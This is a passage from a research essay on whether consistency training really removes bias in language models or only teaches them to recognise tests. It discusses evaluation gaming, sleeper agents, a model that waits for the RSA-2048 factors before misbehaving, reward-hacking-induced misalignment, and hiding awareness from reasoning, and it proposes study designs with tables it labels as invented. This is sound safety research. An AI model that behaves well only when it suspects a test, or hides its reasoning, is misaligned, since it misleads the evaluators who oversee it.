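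Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) also inserted or removed statements of evaluation awareness in open-weight reasoning models, but the answers changed little or not at all, according to Donnelly and colleagues. One possible reason is that a model has something to hide in a test for scheming, whereas on many other tasks it would give the same answer whether or not anyone was checking. Bias tests could be of either kind, because a model probably has nothing to gain from following a black square but may have learned that evaluators look for favouritism.

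Editing the written reasoning also can't rule out that awareness affects behaviour without appearing there. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models that learned in training how evaluations are designed may behave more safely even when they don't mention being tested. They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed models' test awareness through their activations and found that the effects on safety-relevant behaviour differed in size and even direction between models, so more awareness doesn't always mean better behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. High recognition scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a model's test results are misleading.

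Researchers showed as early as 2024, with deliberately trained "sleeper agents", that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training.

A model can also behave well only on tests without recognizing that they are tests. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. After safety training on chat prompts, it looked aligned in chat evaluations but stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. The training may simply not have carried over from chat to agent tasks.

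Kaplan's own experiments give another example. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, part of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to his test questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, as long as no more than three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If a developer tested the model with reasoning on and an operator switched reasoning off to save money, the model would do better in tests than in real use, even though it hadn't recognized the tests. The same could happen with a bias after consistency training, but nobody appears to have tested this.

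### Bias tests as recognizable tests

Many questions in consistency experiments come from MMLU and TruthfulQA. In the table above, the original Qwen model labeled prompts from these benchmarks as test questions more often than any others. Models could therefore often recognize tests in this research, which would make the share $r$ in the earlier formula for the hidden gap large.

But the same table shows that Qwen never mentioned an intent to evaluate it on the MMLU questions. A model can recognize an exam question without suspecting that someone is checking its behaviour, since students also paste exam questions into chatbots. A model that ignores hints whenever it sees an exam question would also ignore them for these students, and the bias would return only in other kinds of request.

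Comparisons of companies have no lettered options, so their format may be harder to recognize. But a story about misconduct at an AI company might make a model suspect a test of its loyalty, while the same story about a drug company would not. If the model became stricter when it suspected such a test, it would do so only in the AI version, which would shrink the measured gap. This is a conjecture, which an evaluator could check by measuring how often the model suspects a test in each version.

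Among the biases companies publish their own tests for, political bias is the closest to those discussed here. Anthropic tests its Claude models for political even-handedness with thousands of prompts covering hundreds of stances. None of the recognition rates above comes from such a test, so they don't show whether models recognize that they are being tested this way.

One way to avoid this problem is to measure bias in real conversations, where the models have no test to recognize. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* applied its bias measure to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses showed signs of political bias. But most conversations presumably have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 dealt with a contested political question, 0.01 percent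 of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones. A bias that only appears when someone compares two responses is also easy to miss in a sample of single responses.

No published experiment appears to show that a consistency-trained model was even-handed *because* it recognized a test. Gupta and colleagues found a position effect, but it appeared among prompts that all looked like exam questions, so it isn't evidence of this. Kaplan came closest to checking directly, by measuring how test-like his questions were. The most test-like questions revealed the effects of harmful fine-tuning at least as much as the others did. This is slight evidence against the idea that models generally behave well on anything that looks like a test, although he studied small models and a different kind of training.

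### Consistency gaming

Test recognition might still appear under conditions that the experiments did not create. The RMCT paper warns that every bias exists because something in training pushes the model toward it, and that consistency training adds an opposing push without removing the original one. If the original push is strong enough, training may settle on a model that is consistent on the training and test prompts but biased elsewhere, which the paper calls *consistency gaming*.

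A toy calculation shows why such a result could be stable. Let $g_C$ be the bias gap on consistency prompts and $g_O$ the gap on ordinary ones. Suppose that the original pressure, for example from human raters who like agreement, favours a gap of $b$, and that consistency training is $k$ times as strong. Training then minimizes

$$L = k\,g_C^2 + (g_O - b)^2.$$

A model that can't tell the prompts apart has to have the same gap $g$ on both. Its best choice is a compromise:

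$$g = \frac{b}{1+k}, \qquad L = \frac{k\,b^2}{1+k}.$$

With $b = 20$ points and $k = 3$, the gap is 5 points everywhere and the loss is 300. A model that can tell the prompts apart can reach zero loss by having no gap on the consistency prompts and the full 20-point gap on ordinary ones. Stronger consistency training increases the reduction in loss from treating the prompts differently. At $k = 19$, the uniform gap shrinks to 1 point, but its loss rises to 380.

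The squares are used for convenience, but the conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that the original pressure continues. Without it, the second term disappears, and a model with no gap anywhere does just as well as one that games the training. The other is that the model can tell the prompts apart without extra machinery. If it needs extra machinery, a weak pressure may not be enough to produce it.

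Existing experiments provide little evidence about the case that worries the RMCT developers. The teams that introduced BCT, ACT and RMCT all started from finished models, and no objective continued to reward the bias during consistency training. A company that added consistency training to its regular process, alongside training on human ratings, would create the competition in the formula. The RMCT developers therefore advise against doing this until researchers have studied the problem. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can worsen faults a model already has.

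### Consistency training against evaluation gaming

The same developers nevertheless see consistency training as a possible remedy for *evaluation gaming*, in which a model recognizes a test and changes its behaviour, usually for the better. The irrelevant feature in this case is the prompt's resemblance to a test. Imran and colleagues leave testing this use to future work.

RMCT suits the idea because it needs no clean prompt, and perhaps no prompt is entirely free of signs of a test. A trainer could write many versions of a task, from obviously artificial to realistic, and match how often the model misbehaves on them. The choice of reference then matters a great deal. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 3 percent of its responses to test-like prompts and in 20 percent of those to realistic ones. With the realistic prompts as the reference, the RMCT reward for a response to a test-like prompt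 is

$$r_i = -(0.03 - 0.20)\,(T_i - 0.03) = 0.17\,(T_i - 0.03),$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the response contains misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. Misbehaving earns about +0.165 and behaving well earns about −0.005. The training rewards the model for misbehaving in tests.

That is intentional. The aim is to make the tests show how the model behaves in real use, so that ordinary safety training can then reduce the misbehaviour they reveal. For a biased model, the gap in a paired test would grow until it matched the gap in ordinary conversations.

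Elstner objected that this kind of training provides no gradient if the model treats every training prompt as a test. In the example, such a model would misbehave in 3 percent of its responses to both kinds of prompt, so every reward would be zero. The developer would then have to hope that the model was suspicious enough on new evaluations and in real use to behave the same way in both.

Using realistic prompts as the reference answers this only if the model finds them realistic. The model need not be fully convinced, because training can still teach it something as long as it behaves differently on the two kinds of prompt. Models have suspected a test even when told that they were deployed, so a sentence in the system prompt probably won't be enough. Records of real use would be a better source of prompts. Ivanov, who managed the RMCT project, reports that he made tests for scheming indistinguishable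 from production data.

Ivanov also disputes that constant suspicion would be so bad. He finds it acceptable for models to suspect a test in real use too, as long as they can't tell the two apart. This seems right for most biases, since a model that always suspected a test, and was even-handed whenever it did, would be even-handed with everybody.

It is less reassuring for a model that is deliberately waiting for a chance to misbehave. *When can we trust model evaluations?* describes a cautious model that assumes it is in an evaluation until it sees very strong evidence that it isn't. The standard example is a model that waits to misbehave until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No evaluator could show it those factors, so the model would pass every test. A model can have a habit of going easy on AI companies without waiting for evidence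 like this, so the example matters more for scheming than for bias.

Elstner's other objection concerns honesty. Unlike a user's guess, a statement such as "you're in an evaluation" is true information about the model's situation. To produce the BCT target, the model has to read the statement, leave it out of its reasoning and write as if it had never seen it. He worried that the model would learn the general rule "know it internally, don't let it into your reasoning." He wasn't sure that this case is clearly different from that of a user's guess, because in both the trainer decides that a feature should not influence behaviour.

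To avoid this, he suggested rewarding only the final action and leaving the reasoning alone. RMCT, which he and Imran conceived, works this way, and on ordinary cues it mostly preserved mentions of the cue. Imran and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed, citing Drori and colleagues (2025), who found two ways in which rewarding outputs can still change the reasoning. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. Training also reinforces such reasoning indirectly if it makes a rewarded answer more likely. A trainer could add a reward for mentioning the feature, but a model might then mention tests because of the reward, which would make the mentions less informative.

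A competing approach tries to change how models act when they recognize a test, without requiring them to ignore or conceal that recognition. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* proposes training models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about the models' behaviour in deployment. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents about such cooperation closed 70 to 100 percent of the gap between test and deployment behaviour in some settings.

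For now, the RMCT developers recommend a more limited use of consistency training. A company would train a separate copy of its model to behave the same way on test-like and realistic prompts, leave the released model unchanged, and run both on the same evaluation. If the original misbehaved in 3 percent of its responses and the copy in 15 percent, the difference would suggest, but not prove, that the original had been gaming the evaluation, because the extra training could have changed the copy in other ways. A self-training control would help show how much of the difference came from fine-tuning in general. If the two models behaved alike, that would be weak evidence that the original was honest, since Elstner's always-suspicious copy would produce the same result.

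## Tests that tell the explanations apart

To separate general invariance, cue discounting and test recognition, a study has to measure the same bias on prompts that range from obvious tests to ordinary requests. Gupta and colleagues combined most of the other parts such a study needs, but all their prompts were exam questions. A larger study could keep their method and add prompts that people wrote for their own purposes.

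### Building the study

1. Give training and testing to different people. One team builds a training set with a single bias, users' guesses about the answer. Another team, which has not seen that set, picks whole families of bias to hold out, such as the authorship of a text, the industry of a company and the order of two options. Trainers who chose the held-out biases themselves could pick close relatives of the trained cue without meaning to.
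2. Fine-tune some copies of the model with consistency training and others as self-training controls, using several random seeds for each. Kaplan found that two fine-tunes on the same data behaved alike within the margin of error, but that some internal readings differed by about 20 percent of the training's full effect. A single run would therefore make probe results look more precise than they are.
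3. Change the position, wording and format of the cue one at a time. In the oil-spill question, the hint could move from the top to the end, or become "my sister reckons it's the second one". Or the lettered options could disappear, so that the user asks in a plain sentence whether spills leave plants with more or fewer nutrients. Two positions, two sets of wordings and two formats make eight combinations.
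4. Include correct cues, both bare ("I think it's A") and with a valid reason.
5. Write down what each explanation predicts for every comparison before running it.

### Natural prompts that have no twin

Each prompt in a test pair may look constructed, even when a model sees the two separately. To avoid this, researchers could recruit several thousand people and ask each for a factual question they want answered and a guess at the answer. Each person would record the guess on a form that the model never sees, and a coin toss would decide whether they also mention it in the prompt.

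For a participant whose guess $w$ is wrong, the bias is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{answer} = w \mid \text{guess in prompt}) - P(\text{answer} = w \mid \text{guess withheld}).$$

This is the BRR, except that different people wrote the two groups of prompts. No prompt has a near-copy elsewhere in the study, and the coin toss makes the two groups equally difficult on average. Participants who guessed correctly provide natural examples of correct cues.

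A similar method works for biases with no neutral version. Each participant could receive the facts of an incident involving a company, randomly described as a drug company or an AI company, and then ask the model about it in their own words.

Using existing chat logs would take less work, but people who mention a guess may ask different questions from people who don't. The logs can also contain prompts that look like tests. Donnelly and colleagues treat WildChat as only a rough proxy for ordinary use, partly because its anonymous users send many jailbreak-style requests.

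### Rating how test-like a prompt looks

The central measurement compares the bias that remains after training with how much each prompt looks like a test. If $t$ is a prompt's rating from 1 (ordinary request) to 7 (obvious test), the share of the bias that survives is

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{gap after consistency training at rating } t}{\text{gap in the self-training control at rating } t}.$$

Test recognition predicts that $S$ rises as $t$ falls. If the cue stays the same, general invariance and cue discounting both predict that $S$ stays constant.

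There are three ways to get the rating, and each has a different weakness.

Researchers can show the model each prompt in a separate conversation and ask how likely the prompt is to be a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that asking this may make the model suspect a test.

The results of a probe on a model's activations depend heavily on the examples used to train the probe. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use. When real user requests were rewritten in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. Adding casually worded test prompts and benchmark-style user requests to the training data reduced that error to 7.2 percent. But Devbunova checked the improved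 probe on new prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognize the sources. A model could switch off a bias in response to either the format or the apparent purpose of a prompt, so a study of consistency training should use both the usual probe and the improved one.

The wording of the examples used to build a probe also affects its results. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built probes from 36 combinations of phrases that identify a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Across the same four models, apparent awareness rose with model size under one combination (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Noël recommends using many wordings and comparing the resulting probes with a direction that carries no information about evaluation. If the surviving bias tracks that direction just as closely, it depends on some surface feature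 of the prompts.

A person or another model can rate how much the prompts look like tests without affecting the model under study, but may miss what that model notices. Kaplan used two other models as raters, but his questions averaged 6 out of 7, so he had few natural-looking ones for comparison.

The study should report the result for each rating separately, since an average could hide a relation that only one of them detects.

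### Matching prompts by difficulty and cue strength

Natural prompts also differ from tests in ways that have nothing to do with recognition. People may ask easier questions, or mention their guesses more tentatively. Suppose that before training, a wrong guess creates a gap of 30 points on test-like prompts and 12 points on natural ones. If training removes 80 percent of the bias everywhere, the gap shrinks by 24 points on the tests but only 9.6 on the natural prompts, even though the model treats both kinds alike.

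Using the surviving share $S$ solves the problem in this example but may fail in others, because a strong cue can be harder to resist than a weak one. Researchers should therefore compare prompts on which the untrained model was about equally biased, as Gupta and colleagues did when they compared cue positions. To measure this bias, researchers could sample 20 answers from the untrained model with the guess in the prompt and 20 with it deleted. Deleting the guess creates a pair of prompts, but this model has had no consistency training that could have taught it to recognize such pairs.

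With so few samples, the estimate for a single prompt has a standard error of about 13 points. Some natural prompts will match a strong test cue only by luck, and their measured bias will fall when the researchers sample again. To avoid mistaking that fall for an effect of training, the researchers should choose the matches with one set of answers and calculate the baseline from a new set.

Researchers should also match the cue's position and wording between test prompts and natural prompts. If test writers put the guess at the top while ordinary users put it at the end, the difference in position alone would make the bias seem to return on natural prompts. Matching discards natural prompts whose cues are too weak to compare with any test, so the result applies only to the stronger cues in ordinary use.

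### How many prompts the study needs

Suppose a wrong guess raises the share of answers that agree with it from 20 to 25 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

prompts. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Together they make 2.8, which is why Kaplan gives the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors.

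Comparing the bias reduction on tests with the reduction on natural prompts is harder. It combines eight rates, because the guess can be present or withheld, the model can be consistency-trained or a control, and the prompt can be test-like or natural. About 1,090 prompts per rate would be enough to detect a difference of about 10 points between the two reductions, and detecting 5 points would take about 4,360. These figures are calculated as if the rates were independent, but both models answer the same prompts, which would usually reduce the error somewhat.

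Recruiting enough people would be expensive. If natural prompts fill two of the four rating bands, the study needs 4,360 prompts with wrong guesses for those bands alone. If 40 percent of participants guess wrong, it would need 10,900 people, and more if matching discards any of their prompts.

Many published bias tests are smaller, sometimes for good reasons. A test designed to detect a drop in bias from 50 to 10 percent needs only about 17 prompts per group. Asking the same question with and without the cue also reduces the number of prompts needed, because most answers stay the same. If the cue moves 8 percent of answers toward the cued option and 3 percent away from it, about 340 questions are enough to detect the 5-point difference. Natural prompts from different people don't have this advantage.

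A test set can also provide less evidence than its number of prompts suggests. The 1,703 items in Gupta and colleagues' test set come from 465 questions, with about 280 items per cue type. In Kaplan's data, similarity among paraphrases of the same question increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. His set of 35 harmful requests had no paraphrases, but it could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. A test that small can show a large effect of training but could easily miss a partial return of the bias on natural prompts.

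### A result that points to test recognition

The figures in this invented table are gaps in percentage points, after matching for difficulty, cue strength, position and wording. Each gap compares 1,090 prompts that contain a wrong guess with 1,090 that don't.

| Test-likeness | Untrained | Control | Consistency training | Removed beyond control | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
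| 4–5 | 25 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| 2–3 | 25 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |

Consistency training reduced the gap by 18 points more than the control did on the most test-like prompts and by 2 points more on the least test-like ones, a difference of 16 points (95 percent interval about 9 to 23). The control's gap is the same in every row, so ordinary drift from fine-tuning doesn't explain the pattern. Cue discounting doesn't explain it either, because the cues have similar wordings and positions throughout.

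The result therefore points to test recognition, but it doesn't show what the model responds to. Training might have less effect on prompts that differ from the training set in length or topic. The researchers should look separately at exam questions that real students pasted into a chatbot and at tests written as casual messages. If the bias disappears on the students' questions but remains in the casual tests, the exam format matters more than whether anyone is testing the model.

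### A result that points away from it

Another invented outcome starts with the same gaps:

| Test-likeness | Untrained | Control | Consistency training | Removed beyond control | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 4–5 | 25 | 20 | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| 2–3 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Here the reduction is almost as large on ordinary requests as on obvious tests. The difference is 1 point, with a 90 percent interval from about −5 to 7. Kaplan reports such a result as an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90 percent interval. Here the bound is ±7 points. The data rule out a reduction that is 16 points smaller on ordinary requests, but not one that is 5 points smaller.

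This result is strong evidence against test recognition, but it can't distinguish general invariance from cue discounting because every prompt contains the trained kind of cue. Testing the biases chosen by the separate team can distinguish them. If the gap between drug companies and AI companies falls from 20 points in the control to 4 after consistency training, and the other held-out families show similar drops, the results favour general invariance. If those gaps stay near 20, the model has learned to discount users' guesses.

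### Changing what the model believes about the situation

The tables show that bias correlates with how much a prompt resembles a test. To find out whether recognizing the test causes the difference in bias, researchers can change whether the model thinks it is being tested while keeping the question the same.

The simplest way to change what a model recognizes is to add a sentence to the system prompt. This almost eliminated the test-marking sign in Donnelly and colleagues' model. Developers can also use *activation steering*, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations as it runs. In the same model, steering toward "deployment" lowered the sign's rate on MMLU questions only from 99.7 to 90.6 percent. A steering experiment that finds no change in bias may therefore have failed to change what the model recognized.

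Steering can work well when researchers know what behaviour to look for. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model toward deployment reduced this behaviour. A 2026 follow-up, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, split a steering direction of this kind into one part for recognizing the situation and another for choosing an action. Steering with a recognition direction made a specially trained model act more as it did in tests, but did not proportionally increase how often it mentioned tests.

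The useful experiment for consistency training is to give the trained model and the control test-like prompts while steering both toward treating the prompts as deployment. Suppose the trained model's bias gap rises from 2 to 14 points while the control's rises from 20 to 22. The bias has then returned mainly in the model that seemed to have lost it, as we would expect if training taught that model to recognize tests. If both gaps rise by 8 points, steering probably makes models follow cues more in general.

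The control is necessary because steering may change more than awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in which suppressing features related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. This result is consistent with evaluation gaming, but a feature for suspicious content may also help a model recognize harmful requests. The follow-up study found this kind of overlap in the open model Kimi-K2.5. Of four steering contrasts copied from Claude model cards, only fiction versus reality carried over, and it changed harmfulness as well as awareness.

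Directions with no connection to testing may have large effects too. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that a direction based on whether a book was on the top or bottom shelf changed a model's rate of attempted blackmail about as much as an evaluation direction did. This is an AI-generated news summary, so the claim needs checking against the team's own data. But *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar, smaller effect from a single random direction, which shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 points at the higher steering strengths.

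Researchers should compare the evaluation direction with several others of equal strength, some random and some built from unrelated contrasts. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions. Researchers should also apply the evaluation direction while the model answers unrelated questions, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did to check whether its directions made a model say yes more often in general.

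The strength also needs checking, because a broken model could look unbiased. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings, and an empty response never agrees with the user's guess.

### What a developer could claim

| Result | Claim it would justify |
|---|---|
| The bias falls only for guesses placed where they were in training | Users' guesses in that position have less effect on exam-style questions |
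| The bias falls at every position and test-likeness rating, but held-out families don't change | The model resists users' guesses in ordinary use too; other biases remain |
| The held-out families also fall at every rating | Training reduced several kinds of bias, including some it did not target, and the reduction extends to ordinary use within the measured margin |
| The reduction fades as prompts look less like tests | The model does better on bias tests, and its scores overstate the improvement for users |
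| The reduction fades, and steering toward deployment restores the bias in the trained model much more than in the control or under unrelated directions | The model's even-handedness probably depends on recognizing a test |
| Correct guesses with valid reasons lose influence | Training has made the model worse at using information from users |

Even the result in the third row wouldn't justify calling the model unbiased or fair, because the held-out families are only a sample and equal treatment can still be too lenient.

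A developer should also state which settings the study used. If customers can switch reasoning off, the developer needs to run the study with reasoning on and off before claiming that the reduction in bias holds in ordinary use. In Kaplan's experiments, reasoning hid much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning.
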